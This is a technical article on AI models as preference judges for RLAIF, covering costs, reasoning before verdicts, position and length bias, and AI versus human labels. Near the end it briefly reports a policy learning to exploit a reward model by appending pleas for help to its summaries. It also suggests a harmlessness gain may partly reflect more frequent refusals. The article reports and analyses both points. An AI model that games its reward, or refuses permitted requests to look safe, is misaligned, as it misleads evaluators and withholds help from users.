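| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.057 | $5,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | $0.023 | $2,100 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 2026 | $0.0045 | $420 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | $0.0002 | $21 |

At Sol's price, a label costs about a 150th of what the human label cost in 2023 and a 13th of what a GPT-4 label cost. Sol is a far better model than GPT-4, so the comparison between them understates how far the cost of a given level of ability has fallen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold every year. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the rate may differ for judging summaries.

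The 61 tokens of reasoning are the least realistic part of the updated calculation. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and users pay for that text as output. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that reasoning models' token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen, so the price of a completed task has stopped falling. If GPT-6 Sol wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each order, a label would cost about $0.023, five times the figure in the table. At about 2,700 tokens in each order, it would cost as much as a GPT-4 label did in 2023.

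## Asking the judge to reason before it decides

The best labelling prompt for summaries asked PaLM 2 to explain its view before it chose. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, helps language models with arithmetic because they can write down intermediate steps and build on them. A choice between two summaries has no such obvious steps, and the evidence that reasoning helps is weaker. Lee and colleagues found small gains, while Wang and colleagues found that newer judges often scored answers less accurately after reasoning.

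### Two steps for one label

Lee and colleagues first replaced the end of the prompt, "Preferred Summary=", with a request to consider each summary's coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality and explain which was better. The request ended with "Rationale:", and the judge wrote up to 512 tokens from there. They then gave the judge the original prompt again, with its rationale inserted before the usual ending. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before, so they still got a soft label.

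The table shows agreement with the human annotators without and with this extra step.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Detailed, 1 example | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
| Detailed, 2 examples | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |

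With the one-line Base preamble, reasoning added 1.2 to 1.4 points on every task. With the Detailed rubric and no examples, it added 0 to 0.6 points. The benefits of the rubric and the reasoning seem to partly overlap, perhaps because both direct the judge to accuracy and coverage. On summaries, the rubric alone added 1.3 points and reasoning alone added 1.4, but together they added only 1.9.

Reasoning lowered agreement on harmlessness by 1.6 and 2.4 points when the prompt also contained worked examples. The prompt's ambiguous wording may also explain this drop, if a rationale that praised the safer response led the judge to choose the wrong digit. To produce the labels that trained the policies, the researchers had the judge reason first for summaries and helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

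### A rationale that misreads the summary

One of the published rationales contains a plain mistake. The post's author worries that a long-distance girlfriend, who has yet to start college, will meet someone else. The first summary blames the insecurity on "lack of college graduation". The judge wrongly took this to mean that the girlfriend had graduated, called the summary inaccurate, and preferred the second one.

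The second summary is clearer and correctly says that she hasn't begun college, so the choice is defensible even though one of the reasons is false. Labeller agreement doesn't reveal such errors because it compares only the choices.

The rationale also begins with "Summary 2 is better" and gives its reasons afterwards. A language model writes its text in order, so those reasons could not have influenced the opening sentence. They could still have changed the label in the second step, but only by outweighing the verdict already written. In cases like this, the judge is mostly justifying a choice it has already stated.

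The prompts with worked examples used a more orderly format, in which the judge rated each summary out of 10 on all four criteria before choosing. On the same pair, the judge now made no false claim about graduation and again favoured the second summary. But agreement over the whole sample was slightly lower with one worked example (77.4%) than with none (78.0%).

### Averaging sixteen rationales

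A single rationale can go wrong, so a technique called self-consistency has the judge write several and combines the verdicts. It had helped Anthropic's team slightly. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 rationales for each pair of summaries and averaged the soft labels.

Getting different rationales from the judge required raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it writes the same rationale every time.

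| Rationales | Temperature | Labeller agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

The researchers suspected that higher temperatures led to worse rationales. In one example, about adopted kittens with a parasite, the first summary calls the parasite Giardia, a detail the researchers consider made up. At a temperature of 1.0, the judge attributed this detail to the second summary and counted it in its favour. But the rationale written at temperature 0 was careless too, since it called the first summary accurate.

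Using four rationales instead of 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points. The samples for a given pair probably tended to contain the same mistake, since 16 rationales should have cancelled out more random, independent mistakes than four. The team did not report results for a single rationale at the higher temperatures, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of temperature from that of averaging.

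### The mean score and the most likely score

Lee's team had used the judge's probabilities instead of its single most likely answer, but had not tested that choice. Wang and colleagues studied it together with reasoning. They tested GPT-4o and three much smaller open models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which specialises in evaluation. They took test pairs from RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety, and maths and code. They also used 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous.

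Each judge worked in three formats. It scored one answer at a time from 1 to 9, scored both answers in the same prompt, or picked the better answer. The team tested every format with and without asking the judge for a short explanation first.

Comparing only the most likely scores often misses a judge's preference. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives the other a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The answers tie on the most likely score, which is 7 for both, but the first wins on the mean, 7.4 to 6.6.

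When Llama scored RewardBench answers one at a time without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs. The mean score picked the right answer on 69% of those pairs, where a tie earned only half a point. Across four judges, three formats, five test sets (RewardBench's four categories and MT-Bench) and prompts with and without reasoning, the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. These cases reuse the same pairs many times and some differences are tiny, so the count is weaker evidence than 120 separate experiments would be.

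When the mean was used, scoring without reasoning beat scoring with it in 30 of 40 cases. The result was different when the judge chose directly between two answers. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, using the judge's probabilities throughout.

| Judge | Scoring one answer, with reasoning | Scoring one answer, without | Choosing between two, with reasoning | Choosing between two, without |
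|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

The small judges scored single answers much better without reasoning, but needed it to choose between two answers. Prometheus depended on reasoning most, and its pairwise accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have been systematically choosing the wrong answer, which suggests that it handled the format incorrectly.

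### How a rationale narrows the distribution

Wang and colleagues trace the losses in scoring to the same overconfidence that reasoning caused in Anthropic's labels. A judge that might otherwise give an answer a 6, a 7 or an 8 settles on one of those scores when it writes a rationale first. GPT-4o's scores for a single RewardBench answer had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 points with it.

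This explains why reasoning hurt accuracy more with the mean than with the most likely score. Averaged over the four judges, leaving out the reasoning raised RewardBench accuracy in single-answer scoring by 6.5 points with the mean and by 1.4 points with the most likely score. For GPT-4o, reasoning raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with the most likely score but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% with the mean.

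A judge's overall view of a pair, taking into account everything it might write, is

P(A is better) = Σ P(rationale) · P(A is better | rationale)

where the sum runs over all possible rationales. Suppose 60% of the rationales a judge might write favour answer A, 40% favour B, and each one leaves the judge 98% sure of its choice. The sum is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. A single rationale gives 0.98 or 0.02. Anthropic's team clamped its labels to limit the effect of such extreme values on the reward model.

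A verdict given without reasoning may not match the average over all possible rationales, but it can keep some of the uncertainty that a single rationale removes. Wang and colleagues measured this with the mean squared error between the judge's probability and the human verdicts, which penalises confident mistakes most. When GPT-4o chose between two MT-Bench answers, reasoning raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%, but also raised its squared error from 0.101 to 0.136. A developer who needs only the winner would therefore keep the reasoning, while one who trains a reward model on the soft labels might do better without it. The team did not train any policies to test this.

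### Why the results differ

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Lee and colleagues asked a large judge, PaLM 2, to choose between two answers and averaged its probabilities over both orders of the answers. The closest match among the newer results is GPT-4o choosing between two answers, where reasoning raised its score by 1.4 points on MT-Bench and lowered it by 1.9 on RewardBench. PaLM 2's gains from reasoning, 0 to 1.4 points without examples in the prompt, are within that range.

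The largest losses came when small judges scored answers one at a time. A slight preference may then show up only in the probabilities of neighbouring scores, and narrowing the distribution erases it. Narrowing does less damage when the judge chooses directly between two answers, because the label only has to fall on the correct side of 0.5. A small judge also has more to gain from reasoning when comparing answers, because it must keep track of both at once.

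Wang and colleagues recommend that large judges choose between answers and small judges score single answers, both without reasoning first. But they tried only one reasoning prompt per format, and it asked for a short explanation. None of their judges had been trained to reason at length, as many current models have been.

### Judges trained to reason

Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning to train the judge itself. The judge reads two answers, one of which is already known to be better, then writes its reasoning and gives a verdict. A program rewards it if the verdict is right. Nobody has to write example reasoning, because training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to correct verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from fixed test sets. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes the lack of systematic studies that use such judges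 to train a policy.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two judges trained from the same base model on the same data, one to reason first and one to give its verdict directly. It makes this comparison at two model sizes, and the table shows the judges' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Category | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
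| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Maths and code | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Average | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Maths and code account for the whole improvement in the average. On the other three categories taken together, the reasoning judge was about one point worse at both sizes. But it gained two to three points on a separate set of human preferences that covers qualities such as clarity and formality, so the benefit isn't confined to maths. The base models had already learned to reason at length, which may have put the direct judges at a disadvantage.

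In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained judges from Llama models on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers. For everyday requests, they made the worse answer by having a model respond to a distorted version of the request, so they needed no human labels. On pairs where one answer is objectively correct, the 70-billion-parameter judge scored 72.9%, up from 65.7% for the original model. On human votes between chatbot answers, it improved only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Neither gain can be attributed to reasoning alone, because the original model had not been trained as a judge.

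Averaging helped these judges but not PaLM 2. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged over 32 pieces of reasoning sampled at a temperature of 1.0, overall accuracy on the two kinds of pairs rose by 1.5 points for their 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.8 for the larger one. This is probably because training uses sampled reasoning and rewards the samples that reach the right verdict, so these judges learn to reason well when they sample. The gain also varied by task, with the smaller judge improving by 2.7 points on objectively correct answers and only 0.3 on human votes.

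Reasoning probably helps most with maths and code because the judge can check the answers. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted the judge to solve such a problem itself before looking for the better answer. They found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the judge's full ability, so they first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by stronger models. Their best judge reached 91.8% on the maths pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark, where the previous best was 73%. In *R3* (2025), removing the reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter judge's training data lowered its RM-Bench accuracy from 83.5% to 71.2%.

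Some recent models can run with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that Qwen3 judges were more accurate with reasoning on, and that better prompts did not close the gap when reasoning was off. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes on three benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The gains were again largest in maths and coding. They were small on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes reasoning made the judge worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

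Larger judges had less to gain, because they were already more accurate without reasoning. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found the same pattern in judges that assess answers about images. Reasoning made small judges worse at single-answer scoring, but those results are not directly comparable, because the newer models had learned to reason at length and Qwen3 was choosing between two answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router, a model that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason. The router aims for the highest accuracy within a fixed token budget. Its training gives extra weight to pairs on which it does badly or uses many tokens, in case future pairs differ from the training data. In their tests, when the data changed, it was more accurate than other routers for the number of tokens used. By this logic, a developer labelling Reddit summaries would have the judge reason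 about only some of the pairs, since a summary offers less to verify than a proof or a program.

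## Showing each pair in both orders

A judge's choice between two answers can depend on which one comes first in the prompt, a tendency known as position bias. Lee and colleagues measured it with their best prompt for summaries. Each size of PaLM 2 judged every pair in the evaluation sample twice, the second time with the summaries swapped. A judge that considers only content picks the same summary both times, so its choice moves from one position to the other. The table shows how often the choice stayed in the same position instead.

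| Judge | Same position both times | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | first (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | second (99%) |

A judge that chose at random would also pick the same position in both orders on about half the pairs, but it would favour each position equally often. The smallest model almost always favoured the second summary on such pairs, so its inconsistency came from position bias rather than random error. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are more capable and so rely more on the content.

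Position bias is still common in newer judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges without a clear order preference. Most of the others tended to choose the version labelled B.

Judges are also less consistent when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders and with ties allowed. When six models of very different ability had written the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs. When one model had written all six, Gemini's rate rose to 25%, and GPT-5 Chat's was 44%. Reinforcement learning is more like the second case, because the competing answers usually come from the same policy.

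People gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of the harder pairs. But different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between them.

### What averaging does to the label

Lee and colleagues dealt with position bias by averaging the soft labels from the two orders. In the earlier example, the judge gave the first summary, A, a probability of 0.71. Suppose it gives A only 0.45 when A comes second. The judge then favours whichever summary comes first, but A's average is 0.58, so the final label still favours A.

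The team did not analyse this step, but a simple model shows what it can achieve. Let d be the judge's log-odds for A if order had no effect, and suppose that coming first always adds the same amount, b, to an answer's log-odds. The label is then

label = ½ · [ σ(d + b) + σ(d − b) ]

The first term is A's probability when A comes first, and the second is its probability when B comes first. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the label can also be written as

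label = ½ + ½ · [ σ(b + d) − σ(b − d) ]

Since σ always increases, the bracket has the same sign as d. The averaged label therefore favours the answer the judge would prefer without the bias, however large the bias is.

But the label becomes weaker. With d = 0.5, an unbiased judge would give A a probability of 0.62. If b is 3, the judge gives A 0.97 when it comes first and 0.08 when it comes second, which average to only 0.52. To match that label, the reward model needs a score gap of about 0.09 instead of 0.5.

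For close pairs, averaging multiplies the label's distance from 0.5 by about 4 · σ(b) · (1 − σ(b)), which is 0.18 when b is 3. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking models from judges' verdicts, describes the same effect. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, a ranking method that ignores order estimates the judge's sensitivity to quality at about 36% of its true value. The formula gives the same result, 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36.

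Averaging shrinks strong preferences proportionally less than weak ones, so it also distorts the scores. Suppose a judge prefers answer X to Y by 2 in log-odds and Y to Z by 2, and so prefers X to Z by 4. With an order effect of b = 3, the averaged labels imply score gaps of about 0.54, 0.54 and 1.86. No three scores can have those gaps, because the first two add up to only about 1.1. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms and estimates each judge's order effect separately instead of averaging its probabilities.

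Averaging the log-odds avoids both problems, because d + b and d − b average to exactly d. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to separate a judge's preference from its position bias. With b = 3, the method recovers the unbiased label of 0.62. For the example with 0.71 and 0.45, it gives 0.59, almost the same as the ordinary average, because the bias there is small.

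However, averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities a lot of weight, so one overconfident rationale could determine the label almost alone. Extreme probabilities are common after a judge has written out its reasoning. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.40 average to 0.70, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.96.

Both kinds of averaging also assume that coming first gives the two answers the same bonus. If B's bonus exceeds A's by more than 2d, both pick the wrong winner. With d = 0.5, a bonus of 3 for A and 4.5 for B would cause this.

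### Dropping inconsistent pairs or calling them ties

Some judges return only a verdict, without probabilities. If such a judge gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders, a developer can drop the pair or record a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie.

In the model above, the two verdicts conflict whenever the bias is larger than the preference. This happens with d = 0.5 and b = 3, and the slight preference for A is lost whether the pair is recorded as a tie or dropped. Recording a tie does some harm here, because a label of 0.5 trains the reward model to score the two answers equally. If the pair is dropped, the reward model can still learn the gap from other pairs. Dropping also suits DPO, which in its usual form needs a preferred and a rejected answer.

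But dropping pairs removes the close comparisons, and a policy in training often produces answers of similar quality. It also shrinks the dataset. At the rates Lee and colleagues measured, about 75,000 of their 92,000 summary pairs would remain with PaLM 2 Large as the judge, and about 40,000 with PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The real losses would probably be larger, because those rates come from pairs on which human labellers were confident. Where probabilities are available, averaging them seems better, since it keeps every pair and at least part of each preference.

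### Judges' preference for longer answers

Swapping the order cannot remove a bias that favours the same answer in both orders. The main example is a preference for longer answers, since an answer's length does not depend on its position. In the model above, this preference changes d itself, so averaging leaves it in the labels used to train the reward model.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied length and position bias together in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four language models each summarised the same 200 science articles from the Guardian, all published after the models' training data ended. Pairing the models in all six possible ways gave 1,200 pairs of summaries. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) each compared every pair in both orders.

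With the models' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. The researchers then set a target of a tenth of the article's length, and a program sent each summary back for rewriting until its word count was within 10% of the target. After that, the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

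The original 74% may not all be bias. The median first draft from one summariser, GLM-4.5-Air, was only 23% of the target length, and drafts that short probably left out important facts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates bias from a preference for completeness by testing judges on padded and truncated answers. Three judges favoured the padded version of an answer, while Claude slightly favoured the original. All four preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so judges can recognise completeness and still reward padding.

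Human labellers also tend to prefer longer summaries, so Lee and colleagues report win rates corrected for length alongside the raw ones.

### The position next to the article

Once the summaries were of similar length, position had a large effect. Zarei and colleagues first made the judges pick a winner every time. They tried two layouts, with the article either before or after the two summaries. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge chose the same position in both orders.

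| Judge | Article first: first summary twice | Article first: second summary twice | Article last: first summary twice | Article last: second summary twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |

Swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek strongly favoured the first summary when the article came first, and the second when the article came last. A developer who reports that a judge favours the first or second answer therefore also needs to give the prompt's layout.

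PaLM 2 fits this pattern only partly. Lee and colleagues put the Reddit post before the summaries. The largest model favoured the first summary, which was next to the post, but the two smaller models favoured the second.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which summary is better. But the pairs with flipped verdicts were hardly more alike in wording than the others, which seems to count against this. The researchers reply that nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, so almost every choice was difficult. Their explanation is plausible, but similar wording does not guarantee similar quality, since a single wrong number can make one summary much worse.

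### Allowing the judge to call a tie

When the team added an "equal" option to the overall question, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations, although the option should help if judges fall back on position when they are unsure. Disagreement here includes pairs on which the judge chose the same position twice and pairs on which it answered "equal" in only one order. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the same position twice on 13% of pairs, down from 27%, but on another 26% it answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

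DeepSeek almost never used the option, yet its disagreement rate when the article came first rose from 53% to 70%. The extra words in the prompt had changed which of the two summaries it chose.

The researchers had more success when they combined the option with a step they call reflection. The judge first analysed each summary separately for factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then received both analyses in its prompt and compared the summaries on each criterion. The researchers used the same analyses for both orders, so order could affect only the comparison.

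| Judge and layout | One overall choice, no "equal" option | By criterion, no "equal" option or reflection | By criterion, with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% |
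| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% |

Zarei and colleagues report that the combination cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without either aid (the last two columns). That baseline was usually less consistent than asking for one overall choice. Compared with the overall choice, the combination lowered disagreement in seven cases but raised it for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

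Much of the remaining improvement came from ties. With both aids, judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the criterion-level comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. This may be reasonable for fluency, where modern summaries differ little. On informativeness, where the judge must decide which facts matter, the median disagreement was still 43%. The study had no human verdicts, so it can't show whether people would have called the same pairs equal. A developer who uses the method to collect preference labels would get more consistent verdicts, but far fewer of them would pick a winner.

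### The order of the score options

A judge that scores one answer at a time can also have a position bias, even though there is no second answer to swap. Its prompt often lists what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge may favour a certain place in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six judges on answers to general questions, stories and news summaries. They used ten orderings of the list so that every score appeared in every place equally often. A judge without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time.

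On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

Averaging the scores over the ten orderings balances out position bias but leaves a judge's other errors. Xu and colleagues compared it with asking the judge ten times in the usual order, which takes the same number of queries. Averaging over orderings clearly improved correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong bias, and the other four results were inconclusive. Random orderings worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orderings gave about 70% of the benefit of ten.

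Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged, while adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

Small shifts in scores can change which answer wins. When the researchers ranked four answers to the same prompt, replacing scores from the usual order with averages over ten orders changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since whole-number scores often tie and averages rarely do. When one prompt asked for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affected the results, moving one judge's average score on a criterion by up to 0.8 points out of 5. Such shifts matter most in direct RLAIF, where the score itself is the reward.

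### Consistent across orders and still wrong

Showing each pair in both orders can reveal some errors, but it cannot show that a judge is right. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would give the same verdict in both orders and would often be wrong. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about contradictions, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. At least one of those verdicts must be wrong, so contradictions set a minimum number of errors, but a judge that never contradicts itself can still make many errors.

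When judging Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same summary in both orders for 82% of pairs, but its averaged labels matched the human choice for only 78%. The judge was therefore consistent but disagreed with the human labeller on at least 4% of pairs. That figure would be about 13% if the averaged labels were no better than chance on the pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order.

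Repeating the same prompt is no better as a test of accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored 300 answers three times each. Their scores hardly changed between runs, but even the better judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem in models answering difficult science questions. When the most consistent frontier model gave mostly the same answer across repeated attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

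Cai and colleagues therefore treat position bias and disagreement with people as separate problems. They first estimate and remove each judge's position bias, then use a limited number of human comparisons to bring the judges' preferences closer to human ones.

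## AI labels against human labels on three tasks

A judge's agreement with human labellers matters mainly because it affects the policy trained on the judge's labels. For each of three tasks, Lee and colleagues trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs of answers, then had people evaluate both. The two policies did about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue, and the policy trained on AI labels was safer on harmful requests.

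### One set of pairs, two sets of labels

The tasks were Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Every policy was a PaLM 2 Extra-Small model, and the much larger PaLM 2 Large supplied the AI labels. Each dialogue task had more than 40,000 pairs, about half as many as the summary task.

For each task, the researchers trained two reward models, also from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. One learned from the human labels, which only marked the better answer. The other learned from the judge's soft labels, using the same cross-entropy loss as Anthropic's project. Under that loss, a label of 0.7 for the first answer has the same effect as ten human verdicts, seven for the first answer and three for the second. Most of OpenAI's summary pairs had a single human verdict, which cannot show that the choice was close. The two sets of labels therefore differed in form as well as source, and the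 researchers trained no policy on hard AI labels to separate the two effects.

The team then trained both policies with REINFORCE, using the same settings, including a KL weight of 0.05. To choose the final version of each policy, they took four checkpoints with high rewards, asked a language model to compare their answers with the SFT baseline's, and read about a dozen answers themselves, so both AI and human judgment influenced the selection whether a policy was trained on AI or human labels.

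In the final evaluation, people saw a post or conversation with answers from several policies and ranked the answers without ties. Three people rated each set of answers, with about 2,000 sets across all evaluations. The raters' agreement (Kendall's W) was 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings. For harmful requests, raters instead marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

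### Win rates and the correction for length

The table shows how often evaluators preferred the first policy in each comparison, with the length-corrected figure in brackets.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF against SFT baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant, but the policies may still differ slightly. With 500 independent comparisons, for example, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

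The correction matters most for summaries, because both trained policies wrote longer ones than the baseline. The average summary had 164 characters for RLAIF, 161 for RLHF and 132 for the SFT baseline. For each pair of policies, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two lengths:

P(A preferred) = σ( a + b · length of A / length of B )

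Setting the length ratio to 1 then gave the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length. For RLAIF against the baseline, this lowered the win rate from 71% to 59%. The RLAIF summaries were about 24% longer on average, so each extra 10% of length added roughly five points.

The length-corrected figures are less certain than the raw ones. In a separate evaluation, RLHF beat the SFT baseline 74% of the time, almost the same as before, but the corrected figure was 67% instead of 61%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may also misjudge how length affects preference. And a longer summary may win because it includes an important fact, in which case the correction removes a real improvement. The safest conclusion is that both policies beat the baseline by a similar amount, and that length explains much of their lead on summaries.

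The team also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither AI nor human labels produced a meaningful improvement after the length correction. The main comparison therefore covers only tasks on which RLHF worked.

### What the harmless rate leaves out

On harmful requests, evaluators marked 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT baseline. Correcting for answer length slightly widened the gap between RLAIF (91%) and RLHF (78%).

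This is the only task on which AI labels clearly won, but the measure can't distinguish a policy that handles harmful requests better from one that is just more cautious. Either policy would have scored 100% by answering every request with "I can't help with that." Unlike Anthropic, Lee and colleagues trained the harmlessness policies on harmlessness labels alone, and their evaluators did not compare how useful the answers were. Some of the 12-point lead may therefore come from more frequent refusals.

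### A less accurate reward model and an equally good policy

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences on every task.

| Task | Reward model from human labels | Reward model from AI labels | Resulting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | level |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | level |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | RLAIF more harmless |

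One reason is that the test favoured the models trained on human labels. The held-out preferences came from the same labelling projects as their training data, so these models could gain accuracy by learning those labellers' habits. This would help less with the final policies, which different people judged.

But this cannot explain the earlier result with the two labelling prompts. Both reward models there learned from AI labels, yet the less accurate one led to the better policy. Even a reward model with 66.4% accuracy, trained on the smallest judge's labels, produced a policy that beat the SFT baseline 68% of the time.

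Accuracy is also a poor guide to which mistakes a reward model makes. Suppose two reward models each misrank a quarter of the test pairs. One is wrong only on pairs of nearly equal quality, which does little harm. The other always overrates summaries that end with a plea for help, and a policy trained on it will learn to write such endings, as OpenAI's over-trained policies did.

Accuracy ignores the size of the score gaps, too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects training by measuring reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among the answers a policy is likely to write. A perfectly accurate reward model could give the policy almost nothing to learn from if it scored the policy's usual answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, with large gaps only between answers the policy almost never writes.

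Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train arbitrarily more slowly than a very inaccurate one. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, some imperfect reward models trained better policies than the true reward did. Because the variance depends on the policy's answers, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

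This could explain the result with the two labelling prompts. The detailed prompt asked the judge to reason, which tends to make labels more extreme and score gaps larger. The policy trained on those labels may therefore have learned more, even though its reward model ranked the test pairs less accurately. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and with only two policies, the difference could also be due to random variation between training runs.

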